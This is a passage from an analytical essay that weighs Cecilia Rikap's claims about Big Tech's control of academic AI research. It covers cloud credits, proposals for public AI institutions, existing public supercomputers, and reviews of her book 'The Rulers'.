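| **Double affiliations** | High, with a significant number in China | High, mostly in the US | Low | Low |
| **Acquisitions** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| **Job advertisements** | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

CSET's rankings support the label for Amazon. The company came fourth for recruiting new PhDs but only eighth for papers at top AI conferences, behind Siemens, Yahoo and NEC. Joint papers are therefore a weak measure of capture, because a company that takes in knowledge and publishes little will hardly appear in the data, even though it fits the idea of predation best.

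Google is a difficult case for the theory. If the company with the most central place in academic AI had gained no clear advantage from it, then a company can be central without capturing the profit. However, Rikap made this judgement in the early 2020s, and research can take years to benefit a company.

Microsoft's 100 most frequent co-authors between 2014 and 2019 included 15 Chinese organisations and another three in Hong Kong. In her lecture slides *Planning (AI) innovation*, Rikap links Tsinghua University with reinforcement learning and Peking University with large language models, and asks whether they were producing frontier AI with Microsoft or for it. Co-authorship data can't show which. Although the slides date from 2025 or later, they use conference papers from 2018 to 2020, so they describe the field before ChatGPT.

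Rikap's book *The Rulers*, published by Verso in 2026, adds 112 interviews at the world's largest firms to data on conferences, patents and investments. A sympathetic review, Critical Takes' *Knowledge predators* (2026), summarises the book as arguing that knowledge flows one way, from universities, start-ups and others to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That describes Amazon's strategy fairly well, but not Google's. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and OpenAI, a competitor, used it to build ChatGPT.

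### Influence over topics and control of them

Rikap writes in her Common Wealth report that Big Tech controls AI research, but most of her evidence is about influence. A company influences a topic when its results lead other researchers to take it up, and controls the topic if it can get them to work on it or make them stop.

The report cites two studies of influence in AI research. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that Microsoft and Google were the most influential organisations, judging by citations. Klinger and colleagues found that companies specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and that the rest of the field was following them. They also found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic research.

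Academics may have followed companies into deep learning because the methods worked, and in one important case the academics were first. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students in Toronto built a deep neural network that easily beat its rivals at recognising objects in photographs, and Google bought their start-up the following year. That order of events counts against the idea that companies planned the turn to deep learning. Companies may still have pushed it further than universities would have, since they could afford much larger models.

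*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) tried to improve on counting affiliations. It traced ideas through the abstracts of AI papers and the citations between them to find which ideas Big Tech had mainly driven. The ideas that spread best came about equally from Big Tech, from universities and from papers that involved both. This is the best evidence here against the view that the field gets its ideas from a few companies. It doesn't refute Rikap's claim about profit, because Google can still profit from an idea that began at a university.

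A single corporate agenda is also hard to identify. CSET examined a decade of papers by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found that the companies often focused on very different subfields. Academics write most AI papers, so they can sustain research on a topic that doesn't interest companies, at least if the work doesn't need expensive computing.

Part of the disagreement is about what Rikap means by planning. Her slides quote a former IBM vice-president who described it as putting great people in contact with great resources, identifying needs and letting them go. Rikap and Lundvall also say that the leading company sets a general direction but cannot foresee every step. In this sense companies probably do plan some academic research, but so does a government that names strategic research areas, as Argentina's did. Planning of this kind gives a company much less control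 than Apple has over Foxconn.

ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, presents Big Tech's research as a public benefit in *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025). It cites the thousands of papers the companies publish each year, their free software tools, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. DeepMind released the structures for anyone to use, and biologists benefit from that.

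Rikap and Lundvall explain that a company might give software away because outside programmers improve it without pay, and because a tool that everybody uses becomes a standard that suits the company's other products. In 2018 about 9,300 developers contributed to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, but only 5,500 Google developers were registered on the site that hosted it, so at least 41 per cent of the contributors came from elsewhere. The public benefited as well as Google, since those outside programmers got a free library.

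The companies' openness also has limits. Social Europe's *Intellectual monopoly capitalism* reports that only 15 per cent of AI papers disclosed their code, and that DeepMind usually didn't. Since most AI papers come from universities, academics must have withheld code too. OpenAI, which Rikap calls a satellite of Microsoft, released GPT-4 in 2023 without revealing the model's size or how it was trained. If company laboratories keep more of their best work secret, paper counts will increasingly understate what the laboratories know, and academics will find it harder to build on that work.

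## Research funding, cloud computing and the public alternative Rikap proposes

Few universities can afford enough of the chips that large AI models need, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent them out. Rikap thinks this gives the three companies a hold even over academics who have never written a paper with them.

### From free credits to dependence

*Cloud credits* are vouchers for free use of the data centres and software that a company rents out as its cloud. Suppose a biology laboratory wants to analyse 50 terabytes of microscope images and can't afford its own machines. It wins a year of credits from Amazon, uploads the images and builds its analysis on Amazon's ready-made tools, because that is quicker than writing its own.

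When the credits run out, the laboratory has to pay Amazon or move. Moving means rewriting the code to work with another provider's tools. The laboratory would once have paid an exit fee as well, which would have been over $4,000 at Amazon's usual price of about nine cents a gigabyte. Since 2024 all three companies have waived that fee for customers who leave altogether, so rewriting the code is now most of the burden of moving.

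In her report for Common Wealth, Rikap explains that credits cost the companies little because one more user adds almost nothing to the cost of a program, and a small research project uses only a tiny part of a huge data centre. In return, the company may gain a paying customer. Rikap adds that it can also see which projects succeed and then buy or copy them.

Rikap documents that the companies give credits to academics, but she infers most of the effects of those credits. Her best evidence of lock-in is about start-ups. On Amazon's cloud marketplace, 2,374 companies each sold a single service, and Amazon has to approve their price changes and takes a fee on each sale. A laboratory doesn't sell anything there, so it can leave more easily. Rikap doesn't report how many laboratories kept paying after their credits ended, or name any academic project that a company copied.

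Rikap's figures for the credits come from 2018, the last year for which Amazon published them. Amazon made 387 awards to 216 organisations, including 49 to the University of California and 32 to Harvard. Only nine organisations received five or more. Rikap calls this distribution highly concentrated, and the top two received 21 per cent of the awards. But the University of California has ten campuses, and the other 214 organisations averaged 1.4 awards each. The figures also do not include the value of each award.

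Harvard's place near the top counts against the idea that laboratories accept credits because they are short of money. Amazon seems to have given credits to places with many good researchers, which rich universities have. Harvard also has the money to leave Amazon's cloud, so the same credits probably create less dependence there than at a poor university.

Amazon has also run joint calls for research proposals with CONICET in Argentina, Brazil's national research council CNPq and the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru. These could matter more than individual credits because researchers learn from a call what they can get funded before they choose a project, and a call that offers Amazon computing favours projects that need it. Rikap points out that Latin American companies tend to adopt new technology late, while the region's best academic teams work at the frontier of their fields.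 That gives Amazon a reason to approach the academics. She doesn't say who chose the topics or what happened to the results, so the calls are evidence that Amazon has access to researchers, but not that it controls them.

Many academics who work on AI make little use of commercial clouds. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that most had no budget for cloud computing and relied on their institutions' own machines. They also found that four chips running better-optimised code could train a language model with a billion parameters in 18 days. A company-scale cluster of 64 chips had taken three days. The sample is small, and a billion parameters is tiny next to a leading commercial model. Still, the survey suggests that academics' usual problem is too little computing, and that dependence on a cloud provider is only one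 possible result.

### A public institution to build AI

Rikap's main answer in the Common Wealth report is a new public research institution, ideally an international one, that would build general-purpose AI models without having to make a profit. She sets five conditions for drawing researchers back from the companies:

- **Purpose:** a clear mission.
- **Processing power:** enough for its own models and for other public research.
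- **Public datasets:** access to data that states and citizens agree to share.
- **Pay:** adequate salaries, which may mean raising academic pay across the board.
- **Peers:** hundreds of experienced colleagues, instead of a professor with a few junior researchers.

The last condition depends on the size of company teams. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed 276 of its employees as authors, and Microsoft staff and outside testers also contributed. Rikap concludes that no university or start-up could reasonably do the same alone.

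Rikap would also restrict companies' access to public data. Her example is GraphCast, a weather model that Google described in *Science* in 2023. Google trained it on records from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation. Google made the model public, but Rikap argues that the company also gained knowledge it could use in services it sells. Under her rule of reciprocity, a company that wanted public data would have to open its own datasets to public research.

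The rule is fair in principle but hard to apply. Anyone can download many public weather records, so a government would have to restrict them for everybody before it could refuse Google. A university spin-off with no data of its own would need an exemption. Much of the data Google and Meta hold is also personal. Rikap wants anonymised data, informed consent and an easy way to opt out, but anonymising isn't always enough to hide people's identities. In 2006 AOL released the search records of about 650,000 users under numbers instead of names, and journalists soon identified one of them from her searches.

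Rikap and Lundvall (2021) recognised in *Alternative futures and what is to be done* that sharing data could even help the biggest companies most, because they have the best algorithms and the most computing power and so can learn more from it than anyone else. They therefore wanted the companies to share algorithms trained on freely gathered data too, and governments to build public infrastructure. Rikap applied this to universities in Social Europe, arguing that algorithms that companies had trained on European data and developed with European universities should be publicly available. That would address the problem of joint papers much more directly than a share in a patent, but it would also give companies a reason to work with universities outside Europe.

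### How the proposals changed

In 2020 Rikap called on academic workers to organise. A year later she and Lundvall still gave workers an important role, and wanted unions to act on political questions as well as wages. They cited the Google employees who in 2018 stopped the company renewing an AI contract with the Pentagon.

Rikap and Lundvall were already proposing clouds owned by states or cooperatives, especially in countries where the American and Chinese companies weren't yet established. They didn't think breaking up the companies would be enough. Ten search engines would each learn from fewer searches than a single one would, so they regarded search as a natural monopoly, a service that a single provider can supply best. But they were uneasy about nationalising it, because governments might use it for surveillance.

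*Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), a white paper Rikap wrote with Paris Marx and three others, proposes public computing infrastructure. It would put search engines and general-purpose AI models under institutions in which both states and civil society have seats. Companies would sell other services in a public marketplace, and governments would provide demand by buying there. This keeps some competition, which Rikap also endorsed in a statement for FEPS's *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty*.

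By 2026 her proposals went further. According to Critical Takes, *The Rulers* calls on public institutions to cut their ties with the three companies and other intellectual monopolies. An autonomous international body would run a public cloud, starting perhaps with healthcare, and a separate international institution would do frontier research. WOZ's *Im Orbit der Giganten* (2026) also reports her saying that corporate algorithms mustn't undermine the critical thinking of students and researchers. This concern about AI's effects on teaching and thought is new, as her earlier work was about who profits.

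For a public university, cutting ties could mean giving up credits, company grants and perhaps professors' double affiliations. If the university left before a public cloud was ready, its researchers would lose computing and might move to a company to get it. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* reports that most companies and states that tried to bypass the three clouds gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind.

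### Who would pay?

In 2021 Rikap and Lundvall proposed taxing digital companies' revenues, because Amazon declared almost no profit. They also proposed a progressive tax on databases, using the floor area of data centres as a rough measure of database size. Floor area is a poor measure, since a building full of chips for training models can hold less data than a small archive. The tax would be global, so that no country could attract data centres by charging nothing, and poorer countries might get a larger share of the proceeds.

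*The Rulers* proposes funding the public cloud from a tax on intellectual monopolies' profits. Those profits have become a more promising source of funding, since Amazon alone made $59 billion in 2024. Getting countries to agree to the tax will be harder than finding profits to tax, because the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies. In 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax to keep trade talks going.

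An institution that only did research would need far less than a full replacement for the commercial clouds, but one the size of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, still wouldn't be enough to match the leading companies. CERN is one of the world's largest scientific collaborations and spends about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year. Alphabet, Google's parent, invested about $91 billion in 2025, mostly in computing. Much of that computing serves customers, so the research gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Rikap conceded in her Social Europe article that Europe would probably never catch up in the cloud as a whole.

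### Public computing that already exists

Rikap was doubtful about Britain's plans for public AI computing. She noted that the £300 million the government had committed was about half what Google was spending on each data centre in 2022, and she wondered whether the scheme would be independent of the cloud companies. It and two others have since given researchers a good deal of computing:

| | Isambard-AI (Britain) | JUPITER (Europe) | NAIRR pilot (United States) |
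|---|---|---|---|
| **Started** | July 2025 | September 2025 | January 2024 |
| **Run by** | University of Bristol | Jülich research centre, Germany | National Science Foundation |
| **Computing** | 5,448 Nvidia chips | About 24,000 Nvidia chips | Time on public machines, plus company contributions |
| **Role of the three cloud companies** | Don't run the machine | Don't run the machine | Contribute computing and credits |

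The American pilot comes closest to what Rikap fears. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its own cloud, and the public programme passes these credits on to researchers. In Bristol and Jülich, researchers use machines that public institutions own.

Those machines still depend on Nvidia. In 2024 Rikap thought that relying on another technology giant would make little difference. In the 2026 interview with Green European Journal, she said Nvidia controls a *chokepoint*, one market that others can't avoid. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control several chokepoints, and also have a *panopticon*, a view of what happens across a whole network. Nvidia can charge Bristol a high price for chips, but it doesn't run the machine or rent researchers their software. By Rikap's own theory, though, buying from Nvidia should leave a university much freer than renting from Amazon.

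The three schemes mostly give researchers time for their own projects, so none is quite the institution Rikap has in mind. Other public efforts have built models. In 2022 more than a thousand researchers from many countries trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its training data and code. Rikap's 2024 statement that nobody could conceive of producing such models without Big Tech was therefore too strong, though both models were well behind the best commercial ones.

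Commercial clouds are harder to replace. The three companies held over two-thirds of Europe's cloud market in 2025, according to EUISS, the European Union's foreign policy research agency. Gaia-X, a European attempt at an alternative, eventually let the American companies take part, and AI Now Institute's *A Public-Interest Digital Industrial Strategy* describes its success as limited. Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) is more hopeful, and reports that some European organisations already run alternatives with varying degrees of public control. A university department can move to one of these services without waiting for Europe to build a cloud as large as Amazon's.

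### Staff, governance and priorities

Pay is the hardest of Rikap's five conditions to meet. Companies have offered a few leading AI researchers packages worth over $100 million, which no public body will match. However, Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on much lower salaries, so purpose and interesting colleagues attract some people. A well-paid public institution could also take staff from universities, as companies do. That is presumably why Rikap suggests raising academic salaries generally, but that would cost far more than paying a few hundred specialists.

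Rikap's own weather example is the best evidence that an international public body can work. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has a clear purpose, its own data and computers, and a large group of specialists. In February 2025 it began running its own AI forecasting model alongside its traditional one, drawing on methods that companies had published, including those of Google's GraphCast, so the centre and Google have learned from each other.

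Weather forecasting is unusually easy to govern, though. Member states want much the same thing, and they can check a forecast the next day. They would find it harder to agree on what AI for the common good should do, or to tell whether it had succeeded. Rikap wants democratic debate to settle such questions at local, national and international level. An international body would still have to decide who votes, and whether a government that pays more gets more say. The worry about surveillance she raised in 2021 also applies to a public cloud that holds health records.

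Public money would not automatically produce better priorities either. Rikap cites her work on the biomedical research agenda to argue that an alternative could pay more attention to prevention and the social causes of disease. But in the same passage she says that public funders, like private ones, have favoured drugs. A public institution would have the advantage of being free to study diseases that offer no profit, but it would need people with different priorities on its committees to use that freedom.

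### Developers outside the three cloud companies

Rikap argues that start-ups and universities can't produce frontier AI without Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Her main example in the Common Wealth report was OpenAI, which received part of Microsoft's investment as cloud credits. OpenAI has since gained some freedom to bargain with competing suppliers. A restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of the company, and OpenAI has signed large computing contracts with Oracle and Amazon. But it also committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Microsoft, and two of its largest suppliers, Microsoft and Amazon, are among the three companies Rikap names.

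Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is in a similar position. Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) notes that it depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing and for marketing its products while competing with all three, as it acknowledged in its stock market filing. Critical Takes also reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a price likely to value it at well over a trillion dollars. That valuation is hard to reconcile with subordination in Rikap's sense, because investors would hardly pay so much unless they expected Anthropic to keep a large part of its profits, which nobody expects of Foxconn. Amazon and Google also gain from Anthropic's success, but through ordinary share ownership.

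Chinese developers are harder to reconcile with her claim. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia chips in China, without using the three American clouds. It released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so others could run it. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the leading American ones. Universities can download and adapt them on their own machines.

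Rikap has partial answers. In the interview with Green European Journal, she restricted her claim about the largest panopticon to Western capitalism, and Critical Takes reports her view that China's alternative relies heavily on copying American technology. She also pointed out that many customers run Meta's open models on the big three's clouds, so those three companies earn money from models they didn't make. The same applies to DeepSeek's models. This is a good argument about who profits from AI, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody else can build it. A developer needs a great deal of computing power, usually from Nvidia's chips, but with enough money it can get this without Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

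### Reviews of *The Rulers*

Reviewers have mostly praised the book. The comments Verso quotes are naturally favourable, but they differ on what Rikap recommends. The Publishers Weekly reviewer read the book as an argument for dissolving technology monopolies, whereas Alex Shephard in The New Republic found it persuasive about the limits of anti-monopoly policy. Shephard's reading fits Rikap's earlier work better, since she and Lundvall thought companies could keep sharing data and research after a break-up.

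Jacobin calls the book exhaustive and highly original. It also calls Rikap's statement that the three companies can control nearly every organisation and nation that relies on AI "a bold claim". The word "nearly" is an important qualification, given the Chinese developers.

Christiaens's review for the LSE Review of Books, *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, compares Alphabet's "extended universe" to Marvel films, which look separate but all belong to Disney. Christiaens counts an AI ethics department at an Ivy League university among the faces of that universe. The comparison makes the theory vivid but gets an important part of it wrong, because Disney owns Marvel and can cancel a film, while Alphabet doesn't own the university and can't dismiss its professors. In Rikap's argument about universities, the claim that companies control them without owning them still needs the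 most evidence.

Critical Takes, though sympathetic to Rikap, mentions that AI answers to online searches are threatening Google's advertising income. This fits poorly with the idea of a lasting monopoly. If Google loses much of that income, a new technology will have eroded the main source of profit for one of the three companies Rikap describes as rulers, as Shaikh's side of the argument would predict. Rikap will have the better case if Google earns the money back by renting out AI from its cloud.
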